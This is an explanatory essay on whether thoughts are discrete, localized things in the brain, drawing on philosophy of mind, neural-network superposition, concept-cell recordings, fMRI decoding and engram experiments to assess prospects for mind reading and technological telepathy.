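# Are thoughts discrete, localized things, and what does the answer mean for mind reading and telepathy?

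## What would it mean for a thought to be a discrete thing?

A thought, in the ordinary sense, is whatever a person has in mind, such as that it is raining or that the train is late. Mind reading is working out what someone is thinking without being told, these days usually from a recording of brain activity. Telepathy is the passing of a thought from one mind to another without speech, writing or gesture. People tend to imagine a thought as an object somewhere in the head, which a good enough instrument could find and a good enough transmitter could copy into another head. Whether mind reading or telepathy could work this way depends on what thoughts physically are.

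The picture dates back to at least 1884, when Mark Twain wrote that people should communicate "by thought only". In 2020, Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants, guessed that people might be able to stop talking within five to ten years. In *Super-cooperators*, Lupyan and Clark call this "good old-fashioned telepathy" and argue that it fails because thoughts have no common format.

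Everyday English also encourages this picture. People put ideas into words, give each other ideas and struggle to get meaning out of a sentence. Reddy, in *The conduit metaphor*, argued that such phrases treat language as a pipe "transferring thoughts bodily from one person to another". But the phrases are weaker evidence of what people believe than they seem. Grady, in *The “Conduit Metaphor” Revisited*, points out that nobody speaks of sealing ideas in a poem, as they might if the phrases came from sending parcels. People also say that tree rings contain the story of a region, though nobody is using the rings to communicate. Grady traces the phrases to broader habits of speech, such as talking about information as the contents of whatever people learn it from, so they probably don't express a theory of thought.

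### Content and vehicle, occurrent and standing

Suppose Ruth believes that the pharmacy closes at six. *That the pharmacy closes at six* is the content of her belief. Philosophers call a content that can be true or false a proposition. The vehicle is the physical state of Ruth that carries the content. According to Egan's *How to think about mental content*, the vehicle has causal powers and produces behaviour, such as Ruth putting on her coat at half past five, while the content is what the vehicle means.

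The sign on the pharmacy door has the same content, but its vehicle is paint. A German customer who has read the sign and thinks about it in German also has a thought with that content. Two people can therefore "have the same thought" while nothing in their heads is physically alike. This is a problem for the parcel picture, because a content has no location and so can't be lifted out of a skull. The vehicle has one or more locations, but copying it is useful only if the copy carries the same content in its new surroundings.

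At twenty to six Ruth looks at her watch and remembers that the pharmacy closes at six. This is an occurrent thought, one she is having at that moment. She goes on believing it for the rest of the week, even while she is asleep, and this is a standing belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a common way to connect the two, which it calls the warehouse model, in which the mind keeps a representation of the fact in memory and retrieves it when needed. According to the entry, most philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this picture. Dispositionalists instead hold that to believe something is to be prone to act, speak and react in certain ways. On their view, Ruth's standing belief need not be an item inside her.

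The difference matters for mind reading. To catch Ruth's thought at twenty to six, a mind reader would have to record an event as it happens. But while she is thinking about football, her brain activity may contain no trace of her belief.

### Four claims in one word

"Discrete" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The most familiar claim is that the vehicle of Ruth's belief occupies some small region of her brain, as a word occupies a spot on a page.

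The claim that a thought has a place in the brain is easy to confuse with the claim that it is stored separately. Ruth's brain may store the pharmacy's hours separately from everything else she believes, so that a surgeon with perfect tools could delete that one belief without disturbing any other. (Philosophers debate a similar claim, called propositional modularity, that beliefs are separate states that individually cause behaviour.) Either claim can be true without the other. Dan Lloyd, in *The current state of the art in imaging thoughts*, describes a possible brain in which each function involves several scattered regions that together do that job and no other, so the network is separate even though it is spread out. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe the reverse case, in which two mental images are alternative patterns of activity in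 the same module. The images share one place, and the brain does not keep them apart within it.

Thoughts might also be discrete in time, each with a definite start and end. This claim makes sense only for occurrent thoughts, since a standing belief may last for decades. The philosopher Peter Geach rejected William James's description of consciousness as a stream and held that thoughts "can be counted off discretely", with no gradual passage between them. Smooth brain recordings would not prove Geach wrong. Elijah Chudnoff notes in *Cognitive Phenomenology* (2015) that continuous brain processes could still make up a sequence of separate thoughts, perhaps with a new one counted each time some threshold is met.

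The last claim is that everyone who believes that the pharmacy closes at six has the same kind of vehicle for that belief. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's hypothesis of an innate "language of thought", common to the whole species, comes close to this. If it were true, a recording from Ruth might make sense in anyone's head. This claim does not follow from the others, because Ruth and her neighbour might both store their beliefs as separate items but in private codes with nothing in common.

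### Local and distributed codes

A network of simple parts could store information without keeping each item separate. A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses and sends out electrical pulses at a faster or slower rate. Artificial neural networks are simplified models of this arrangement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes them, their units stand in for neurons, and numbers called connection weights stand in for the effects of synapses.

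Each unit has a number called its activity level. A typical unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. If two units with activity 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 2 and −1, the third receives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The list of activity levels at one point in the network's processing is called its activation. Activations change from moment to moment, while weights change with learning, so it is natural to look for occurrent thoughts in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights.

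Hinton and colleagues contrast local representations, in which each item has its own unit, with distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items. They write that distributed patterns "do not exist anywhere" when they are not active. The network can recreate a pattern because learning has adjusted the weights, but every weight helps to store many patterns, so no single place holds a particular memory. If Ruth's brain works like this, her belief about the pharmacy has no particular location while she sleeps.

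Codes that use fewer units can become ambiguous when two objects are present. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with an example adapted from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each object. A code that combines features needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns. If a red circle and a blue square appear together, the active units in the eight-unit code are red, blue, circle and square, exactly as they would be for a blue circle and a red square. In the four-unit code, the two objects' combined patterns may match the pattern of a different object. The local code avoids both problems because each object has its own unit.

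Olah notes that a decoder, a statistical model that infers content from activity, could detect "red" in the sixteen-unit code by adding up the activity of the four units for red objects, even though the network has no separate item for red. For mind reading, this means that being able to decode some content does not show that the system stores it separately.

### Three concepts in two units

Storing several items as overlapping patterns in the same units or connections is called superposition. It comes in degrees, according to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, since two items may share some of their units and not others. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with colours that shows how such a code could be read.

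Suppose a network has two units and represents the three concepts red, green and blue. The two units' activity levels give a point on a flat sheet, so each concept can be an arrow of length 1 drawn from the centre. Red points at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. As pairs of activity levels, red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are active, the network's state is the sum of their arrows.

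We can test for a concept by taking the dot product of its arrow with the state, which means multiplying their first numbers together, multiplying their second numbers together, and adding the results. If only red is active, red scores 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and green scores −0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5.

| Active concepts | State | Score for red | Score for green | Score for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
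| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple rule, "present if the score is above zero", gives the right answer for every single concept and every pair, but it requires both units. Neither unit is dedicated to one colour. The first has the value −0.5 for both green and blue, so someone watching it alone could not tell them apart. The rule fails when all three concepts are active together, because the arrows cancel and the state is identical to that of a network with nothing active.

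Decoding is harder when concepts can be active to different degrees. If red is at full strength and green is at 0.4, the score for green is −0.1, so the simple rule misses it. A better decoder can recover both strengths exactly if at most two colours can be active, because then only a mixture of red and green reaches a point between those two arrows. Without that limit, no decoder can do this, because, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues show, a dark red (one third red, nothing else) and a salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) produce the same state.

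Readability, then, depends on the code, the decoder and how much is active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind still recovers each one to a stated accuracy. The kind of decoder makes a large difference in bigger networks. If a single linear map, which only multiplies and adds, must work for every combination of active features, doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the units required. Methods that search for a small set of features to explain the network's state need only a little more than double the units.

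*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that training alone produced such triangles in small networks, along with pentagons and other regular shapes. The paper called it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

Colours are also easier than whole thoughts, because a proposition has parts in particular roles and simple addition loses the roles. The arrows for "dog", "bites" and "man" have the same sum whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. Hinton and colleagues deal with this by giving each role its own group of units, so that one group holds the pattern for whoever acts and another holds the pattern for whoever is acted on. Each role then has a fixed place, but the concepts that can fill it still share units.

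### Reading, translating and writing

Telepathy here means the transfer of thoughts by physical means, such as electrodes, scanners, magnetic coils and computers. Whether anyone has paranormal powers is a separate question with its own evidence, and nothing here depends on the answer.

To pass Ruth's thought to a second person, Omar, a device has to read the state of Ruth's brain and infer its content. It then has to translate that state into one that would carry the same content in Omar, and write the new state into Omar's brain. A 2014 experiment by the computer scientist Rajesh Rao's team, which Lupyan and Clark describe, included very simple versions of all three steps. One player could see the target in a video game but could not fire. Electrodes on that player's scalp picked up brain activity, which triggered a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex of a second player, whose hand then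 pressed the button. The researchers had fixed the translation in advance, and the system transmitted a command to a muscle.

For richer thoughts, the steps depend on different senses of "discrete". The three colours show that reading can succeed even if concepts don't each have a dedicated place or separate storage. If thoughts had the same form in every mind, translation would be close to copying. Otherwise, someone has to work out how Ruth's code maps onto Omar's.

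Shared storage causes the most trouble when a telepath tries to write a thought into someone else's brain. An occurrent thought might need only a brief pattern of activity, but a lasting belief needs changes to the connections, which also store other beliefs. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Because its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the same changes lead it to predict that gorillas like onions too. This is usually a useful way for a person to learn, but a telepath who wrote "the pharmacy closes at six" into Omar's connections could also change what he expects of the bakery next door.

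## Does a thought sit in one place in the brain?

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, spent about thirty years looking for where a rat's brain stores the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves. He trained rats to run mazes, destroyed part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and tested the rats again. Rats that had lost more cortex made more errors, but it made little difference which part they had lost. Lashley concluded that, for tasks like this, one part of the cortex can stand in for another, and called this equipotentiality. By 1950, when he reviewed the work in *In search of the engram*, he had found no spot whose removal deleted the memory.

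These experiments don't show that the memory was everywhere. A rat in a maze can use sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own turns, which depend on different parts of the cortex. If it stores something about the route in each of them, any large wound will remove some, but not all, of what it knows. Lashley also concentrated on the cortex, so a memory trace in deeper structures could have survived.

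A thought could use several regions of the brain without using all of them. In *The current state of the art in imaging thoughts*, Lloyd describes Lashley's view, that every region takes part in every function, as one extreme. In what Lloyd calls a sparsely distributed network, each function uses some regions but not others, and each region helps with several functions. If a scan shows ten active spots during a task, we need to know what else each spot does to tell whether they form a dedicated network or a shared one. Lloyd checked this for 41 standard areas of the cortex, using a database of scanning experiments. The average area appeared in about 14 papers, and most areas were active in very different tasks. But these were early scans, and each area contains a huge number of neurons, so two tasks might have used different cells in the same area. To find out, researchers have to record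 from the cells themselves.

### Cells that respond to one person

The most extreme form of localization would be a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for your grandmother and is the only neuron that does so. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* traces versions of this idea to William James, Jerzy Konorski, Jerry Lettvin and Horace Barlow. If the idea were right, the concept of the pharmacy that Ruth uses when she thinks "the pharmacy closes at six" would sit in a single neuron.

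Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, reported cells that looked a lot like this. They worked with eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and fine wires at the tips picked up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a deep region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures produced a response, and later showed the patient three to eight versions of each.

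Researchers recorded from 993 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to fewer than 3% of the pictures. Fifty-one responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, with about five spikes each time, and was nearly silent for most other pictures. It did not respond to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

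In one patient, a cluster of cells responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient thought the building was.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. Sessions lasted only about half an hour, so the researchers could test just a tiny fraction of what each patient knew. If each cell responded to only one thing, they would have been very lucky to show the patient a picture of it.

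### Counting the cells

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) turned this point about luck into a calculation. It defines a cell's sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the things a person can represent that make the cell fire. If someone can represent 10,000 things, a grandmother cell has *a* = 1/10,000. In a fully distributed code, each cell responds to half of them, so *a* = 1/2. The researchers started by treating every value of *a* as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to find which values best fitted recordings from 1,425 units in 11 patients. They found that *a* was probably between 0.2% and 1%, with an average estimate of 0.54% under a strict test for what counted as a response.

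We can see why grandmother cells fit the data badly by calculating how many cells should respond in a session. The average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each cell responded to only one of 10,000 things, the chance that this thing was among the pictures would be 88 in 10,000, or about 0.9%. A session would then find 0.4 responsive cells on average. If *a* is 0.54%, the chance that a cell responds to none of the 88 pictures is 0.9946 to the power of 88, or 62%. The other 38% of cells should respond to at least one picture, which makes about 16 per session.

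The real sessions produced about eight. That is half the number predicted from the 0.54% estimate, but around twenty times the number expected if the cells were grandmother cells. The calculation assumes that all cells have the same sparseness, so the shortfall may mean that some are much more selective than others.

By this estimate, a typical picture would activate about 5 million of the roughly one billion neurons in the two medial temporal lobes. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

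These figures are probably too high. Many neurons near an electrode stay silent and go uncounted, and the patients saw familiar things, which may produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues also consider that these cells may represent a few hundred recent or familiar things, rather than everything the person knows. In that case, each cell might respond to only one or a few of them. Even then, millions of cells would respond to each picture, so the brain could not store its concept of Jennifer Aniston in a single cell.

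### A concept is only part of a thought

Neuroscientists now call these neurons concept cells, but a concept cell for the pharmacy would not be a cell for the thought that the pharmacy closes at six. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports an experiment in which researchers told patients two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to that person or place, 97% responded the same way in both stories as the patients learned them, and all of them did when the patients recalled the stories. Fewer than 1% of the other neurons responded to a person in only one of the stories. The researchers could tell from the neurons which person or place a story was about, but not which story it was. A mind reader with access only to Ruth's pharmacy cells might know that she was thinking about the pharmacy but not whether she thought it was open.

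Experience can also change what a concept cell responds to. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a cell that responded to the actors Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. They suggest that overlapping groups of concept cells record which people and things belonged to the same event. On their account, the cells act as pointers to details such as faces and sounds, which the brain stores across the cortex.

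Other researchers have argued that some of these cells respond to shared visual features rather than to concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the evidence for such "feature neurons" came from showing each picture only once and using a lenient test for a response. They add that the responses came more than 400 milliseconds after the picture, which is late for visual perception. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, but the responses to written names support him, since the words "Halle Berry" don't look like a picture of her. However, only eight of the 132 responsive units in the 2005 study responded to both a person and that person's name, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

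Representing a broad category seems to involve more cells than representing an individual person. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories. A decoder trained on the pattern of activity across many units could identify the category of pictures left out of its training. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, which analyzed 721 cells, likewise describes the representation of five picture categories as spread across groups of hippocampal neurons. These findings need not conflict with the existence of very selective cells, because a cell that fires for one horse and a cell that fires for one spider both carry some information about whether the patient is looking at an animal.

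### Patterns across the cortex

Concept cells are in the medial temporal lobe, but much of what people know about faces, objects and words depends on other parts of the cortex. Most of the evidence about those areas comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. It divides the brain into boxes called voxels, a few millimetres across, each containing many thousands of neurons.

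By 2001, researchers had used fMRI to find one area on the underside of the brain that responds most strongly to faces and another that responds most strongly to places, which suggested that the brain represents faces in the first area and places in the second. *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, by Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, tested whether each kind of object instead produces its own pattern of strong and weak responses over a wide stretch of cortex. The researchers scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense patterns. They split each person's scans into two halves and checked, for example, whether the pattern for chairs in one half looked more like the pattern for chairs or the pattern for shoes in the other.

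The patterns picked out the right category in 96% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories in a comparison, accuracy fell only to 94%. Even within the area that responded most strongly to faces, the pattern identified categories 83% of the time, though it failed for shoes. So the weaker responses also carried information, and the face area carried information about other categories as well.

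This shows what an observer can learn from the patterns, which may differ from what the rest of the brain uses. Haxby and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't explain why some people lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage but can still recognise other things. If the brain's responses to faces and objects are spread over the same cortex, it isn't obvious how an injury could affect only face recognition.

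In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a model of object recognition on six categories of photographs and analysed its activity as if it were a brain scan. Its results matched both Haxby's study and a later fMRI study that had seemed to contradict Haxby's. If the same mechanism can produce both sets of results, we can't tell from such scans alone how the brain is organised.

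Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, looked for word meanings across the whole cortex. Seven people lay in a scanner and listened to more than two hours of stories from a radio programme. The researchers described each word by how often it occurs near each of 985 common words in a large collection of English text. The resulting list of numbers for "month" is similar to the one for "week" but not to the one for "tall". For each voxel, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted its response from these lists, and they tested the formulas on a new ten-minute story.

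The predictions worked over large parts of both hemispheres. Huth and colleagues drew up an atlas with 77 areas on the left and 63 on the right, each responding most to particular topics, such as social life, numbers or touch. The atlas fitted all seven listeners reasonably well. Several areas usually responded to the same topic. *Linking Neural and Symbolic Representation and Processing of Conceptual Structures* interprets these areas as parts of a network of cells, with one network for each concept. A word like "coloured" can activate an area near the visual cortex and another near the front of the brain. Because the atlas maps responses to topics over hours of listening, it can't show where any one thought occurred.

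### Single neurons and the meanings of words

A voxel that responds most to one topic could still contain neurons that respond to others. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 individual neurons in the left prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, in 13 people who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. They sorted the words into nine groups, such as food, animals and actions. Forty-eight neurons responded selectively, most of them to a single group. Using these cells together, a decoder picked the right group for a new word 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

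The cells responded to meaning rather than sound. Their activity differed more between "son" and "sun" than between pairs like "son" and "dad", which sound different but have related meanings. Their activity also depended on the sentence, not just the word. The researchers scored selectivity from 0, for a cell that responds equally to every group of words, to 1, for a cell that responds to only one group. When they tested nine of the selective neurons with the same words in a jumbled order, the average score fell from 0.34 to 0.19.

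Jamali and colleagues suggest that a small patch of cortex may be able to represent complex meanings "largely in their entirety". Their claim is about how much information one patch contains. Other patches may contain the same information, so the claim does not imply that a thought sits in only one place. Their decoder was also coarse, since it could tell food from animals but was not used to tell soup from bread.

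Other recent recordings also find meaning mixed with other information. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* reports recordings from tiny electrode arrays in the upper temporal lobes of three people. Speech sounds and word meanings were both spread across the local population of neurons. Larger electrodes nearby on the brain's surface detected no change in signal power, so a coarser instrument could have missed this activity. *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* covers 1,770 neurons in the hippocampus and the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, and gives examples of cells that encode the meaning of pictured objects.

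### Who did what to whom

A list of active concepts would be the same for "the grandfather kicked the baby" and "the baby kicked the grandfather" because it leaves out who did what to whom. In the first experiment of *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, Frankland and Greene (2015) used fMRI and found that activity patterns in one region of the left temporal lobe distinguished between such sentences. The patterns also predicted responses in the amygdala, which depended on whether the baby was kicking or being kicked.

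In their second experiment, Frankland and Greene found two neighbouring patches within this region. The pattern in one carried information about who acted, and the pattern in the other about who was acted on. "Grandfather" would produce a pattern in the first patch when he kicks someone and in the second when someone kicks him. Frankland and Greene compare the patches to registers in a computer, which are fixed locations whose contents change. This arrangement is close to Hinton and colleagues' solution for artificial networks.

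Location helps mark a concept's role here, but each place belongs to a role rather than a thought, and many different thoughts use the same place in turn. The sentences were also simple, each describing one thing acting on another. It is less clear where the parts of "the pharmacy closes at six" would go, or those of "Omar thinks that Ruth thinks that the pharmacy is closed". Nine years later, Jamali and colleagues, working with single neurons, still list how word meanings combine into sentence meanings as unknown.

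### Recordings from a whole brain

Each human study samples a few spots or uses a coarse instrument, but researchers can do better in mice. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that twelve laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory all ran. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse got a drop of water for turning a wheel to bring it to the centre. The laboratories recorded 621,733 units across 279 brain areas in 139 mice.

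Signals showing which side the pattern was on appeared first in the brain's visual areas. They reached the main visual cortex about 40 milliseconds after the pattern came up, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain at around 100 to 120 milliseconds. Only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right once the researchers had allowed for the mouse's choice and other factors. More neurons, about 4%, reflected the coming choice before the wheel moved, and these were in regions from the cortex to the hindbrain. The researchers could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 areas they analysed, and could tell from nearly all of them whether the mouse had just received a reward.

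Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few systems support a behaviour like this one. They are more cautious about what each area contributes. The reward signal, for instance, may mostly reflect the licking that follows a reward, and movement may change the state of the whole brain. Finding choice-related activity in an area doesn't prove that the area helped make the choice.

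In a smaller study, *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) trained mice to report changes in an ambiguous image. After training, a small share of the neurons in most brain areas added up the evidence. In another smaller study, *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) found more division of labour in the mouse cortex. They could decode sounds from the auditory cortex, whatever reward the mouse expected, and choices from part of the motor cortex. They argue that the task requires localized computations. The two findings are compatible, because a brain can have specialised areas and still spread their results widely.

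Choosing whether to turn a wheel left or right is much simpler than thinking about a pharmacy. If even that choice involves neurons all over a mouse's brain, it would be surprising if Ruth's thought were confined to one spot in hers.

### Memory traces

The brain activity described so far occurs while an animal or person is seeing, hearing or doing something, but a memory has to survive when nobody is thinking about it. Sixty years after Lashley, researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a way to mark the cells involved in a memory. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used mice whose hippocampal neurons would make a light-sensitive protein if they were active during a chosen period. During that period, the mice received electric shocks in a chamber. The researchers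 later put them in a different chamber, where nothing bad had happened, and shone light into the hippocampus through an optical fibre. The marked cells fired and the mice froze, which is a sign of fear. Mice whose cells had been marked during a harmless experience did not freeze.

The same laboratory then produced a false memory. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a false memory in the hippocampus*, marked the cells that were active while mice were in a safe chamber, then switched those cells on while the mice received shocks somewhere else. The mice later froze in the safe chamber, where they had never been shocked.

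The hippocampal cells that the light reactivated were enough to set off some recall, but they were probably a small part of the memory's whole trace. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* (Roy, Park and colleagues, 2022) examined 247 regions in mice that had learned to fear a chamber, and identified 117 as likely to hold part of the trace. Reactivating the marked cells in several regions together produced stronger recall than reactivating those in one region.

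Nobody can mark cells in this way in people, so the human evidence is less direct. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* compares how neurons responded when people first saw an item and when they saw it again. Signs of sparse coding, in which a few neurons account for much of the response, appeared only for items that people remembered, and only in neurons whose firing had risen when the item first appeared. Of the regions recorded, only the hippocampus showed this pattern. The result fits the idea that a small group of cells encodes each new memory, but the study didn't switch the cells on or off, so it can't show that they cause remembering.

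### What damage and stimulation can show

Shining light on a few cells in a mouse's hippocampus can set off activity in many other regions, and the mouse's fear may depend on all of them. When stimulating a spot brings about a thought or memory, we can conclude that activity there can trigger it while the rest of the brain is working, but not that the rest of the brain is unnecessary.

Evidence from brain damage is just as easy to misread. Arruda and Quian Quiroga discuss the patient H.M., whose surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides to treat epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form new memories and had lost some recent ones, but he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. He knew he had once had a birthday party, but not where it was or who came. The operation seems to have removed something that his memory of the party needed, while leaving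 his knowledge that it had happened.

In semantic dementia, which shrinks the front of the temporal lobes, people lose their knowledge of what things are but still speak fluently. Briefly disrupting the same area magnetically in healthy volunteers also impairs tasks that depend on meaning, but not other tasks. The area may store concepts, or it may be a hub that combines features stored in other regions, an explanation Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe. Suppose Ruth's brain stores the colour of lemons in one region, their taste in another, and the link between them in the hub. If she lost the hub, she might no longer be able to think that lemons are yellow and sour, even though the hub never stored their colour or taste.

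We should also avoid inferring too much when damage has no effect. Meshulam and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes silence a region known for decision signals without changing an animal's behaviour much. Other regions may be able to do the same work. This may also be why Lashley's rats could lose almost any single part of the cortex and still remember something of the maze.

### Sparse but distributed

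Neuroscientists often describe the codes for concepts and memories as sparse but distributed. They are sparse because only a small fraction of the available cells help encode each item. They are also distributed because a small fraction of a billion cells can still be millions, and each of those cells helps encode other items too.

If Waydo and colleagues' estimate of 0.54% applies to Ruth's concept of the pharmacy, about 5.4 million of her medial temporal neurons would respond to it. If the neurons for different concepts overlap only by chance, 0.54% of those, or about 29,000, would also respond to any given unrelated concept.

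Such a code has advantages for a mind reader. If one cell fires, Ruth could be thinking of any of the 50 to 150 things that activate it. If a second, unrelated cell fires at the same time, only about 0.54% of those things, on average less than one, would activate both. A mind reader could therefore identify the pharmacy from a handful of cells, provided they already knew what each cell responds to and Ruth was thinking about one thing at a time. Finding the right cells is harder, because only about five in every thousand randomly chosen neurons would respond to the pharmacy.

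A surgeon trying to remove Ruth's concept of the pharmacy would achieve almost nothing by destroying one of its cells. Destroying all 5.4 million would also destroy about one in 185 of the cells for each unrelated concept, and probably a larger share of the cells for things she associates with the pharmacy, such as medicines, its street and the bakery next door.

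## Are beliefs stored as separate items?

Even if the brain uses overlapping groups of cells for different concepts, it might still store each belief as a separate item. The books in a library all use the same 26 letters, yet a librarian can remove one book without disturbing the others. Ruth's beliefs seem to work like this, since she could forget when the pharmacy closes and still remember where it is.

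Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that a brain could hold plenty of information without storing any of it this way, and that a person with such a brain would have no beliefs. Philosophers call the view that beliefs do not exist eliminativism. The argument treats everyday talk about beliefs and desires as a theory that people use to explain behaviour, and which could turn out to be false, as theories about witches did. It then goes as follows:

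1. People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states that have content and individually cause behaviour.
2. Some neural networks store information without having any such states.
3. If networks of this kind are the right account of human memory, what they contain is so unlike beliefs that we should conclude that beliefs don't exist, rather than that we were wrong about what beliefs are like.

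Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory works like these networks, and they expected some readers to use the argument in reverse, as a reason to reject the networks.

### Car keys and a lying butler

They call the combination of claims in the first premise propositional modularity. To show that it is part of common sense, they describe a man called Henry who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. The story makes sense, which suggests that people think beliefs can be lost one at a time. Henry needed to know about cars and refrigerators to have this belief, but once he has that background, he can gain or lose the belief alone.

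In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief, or both together, might have caused him to conclude this. People ordinarily assume that one of these explanations is correct, even if nobody can find out which.

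Many older models of memory stored beliefs as separate items. In Collins and Quillian's semantic networks, every proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. Someone could delete the proposition that cats have paws by removing one node, and could check whether that node was active while the model answered a question.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts most of this but doubts that beliefs come and go one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can call him. It is more accurate to say that people gain and lose beliefs in small clusters.

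### Sixteen propositions in one network

To support the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network to sort sixteen propositions into true and false. The network has sixteen input units, which feed four hidden units, which feed a single output unit. The researchers entered each proposition by switching on a particular set of input units. The first eight specify an animal, and the last eight specify something the animal might have.

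| Proposition | Input units (1 = on) | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 00001100 | 1 (true) |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 00001100 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs (second network only) | 11110000 11001000 | 1 (true) |

A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for some propositions that were not in its training data, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

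No weight or unit stands for the belief that dogs have fur, because the network uses the same ones for many propositions. The code for every animal begins with two 1s, so the weights leading out of the first two input units affect all sixteen answers. Every other input unit that is used at all is used for at least five of the propositions. The network computes every answer using the same four hidden units.

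Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a network like this used one stored proposition or another to reach an answer.

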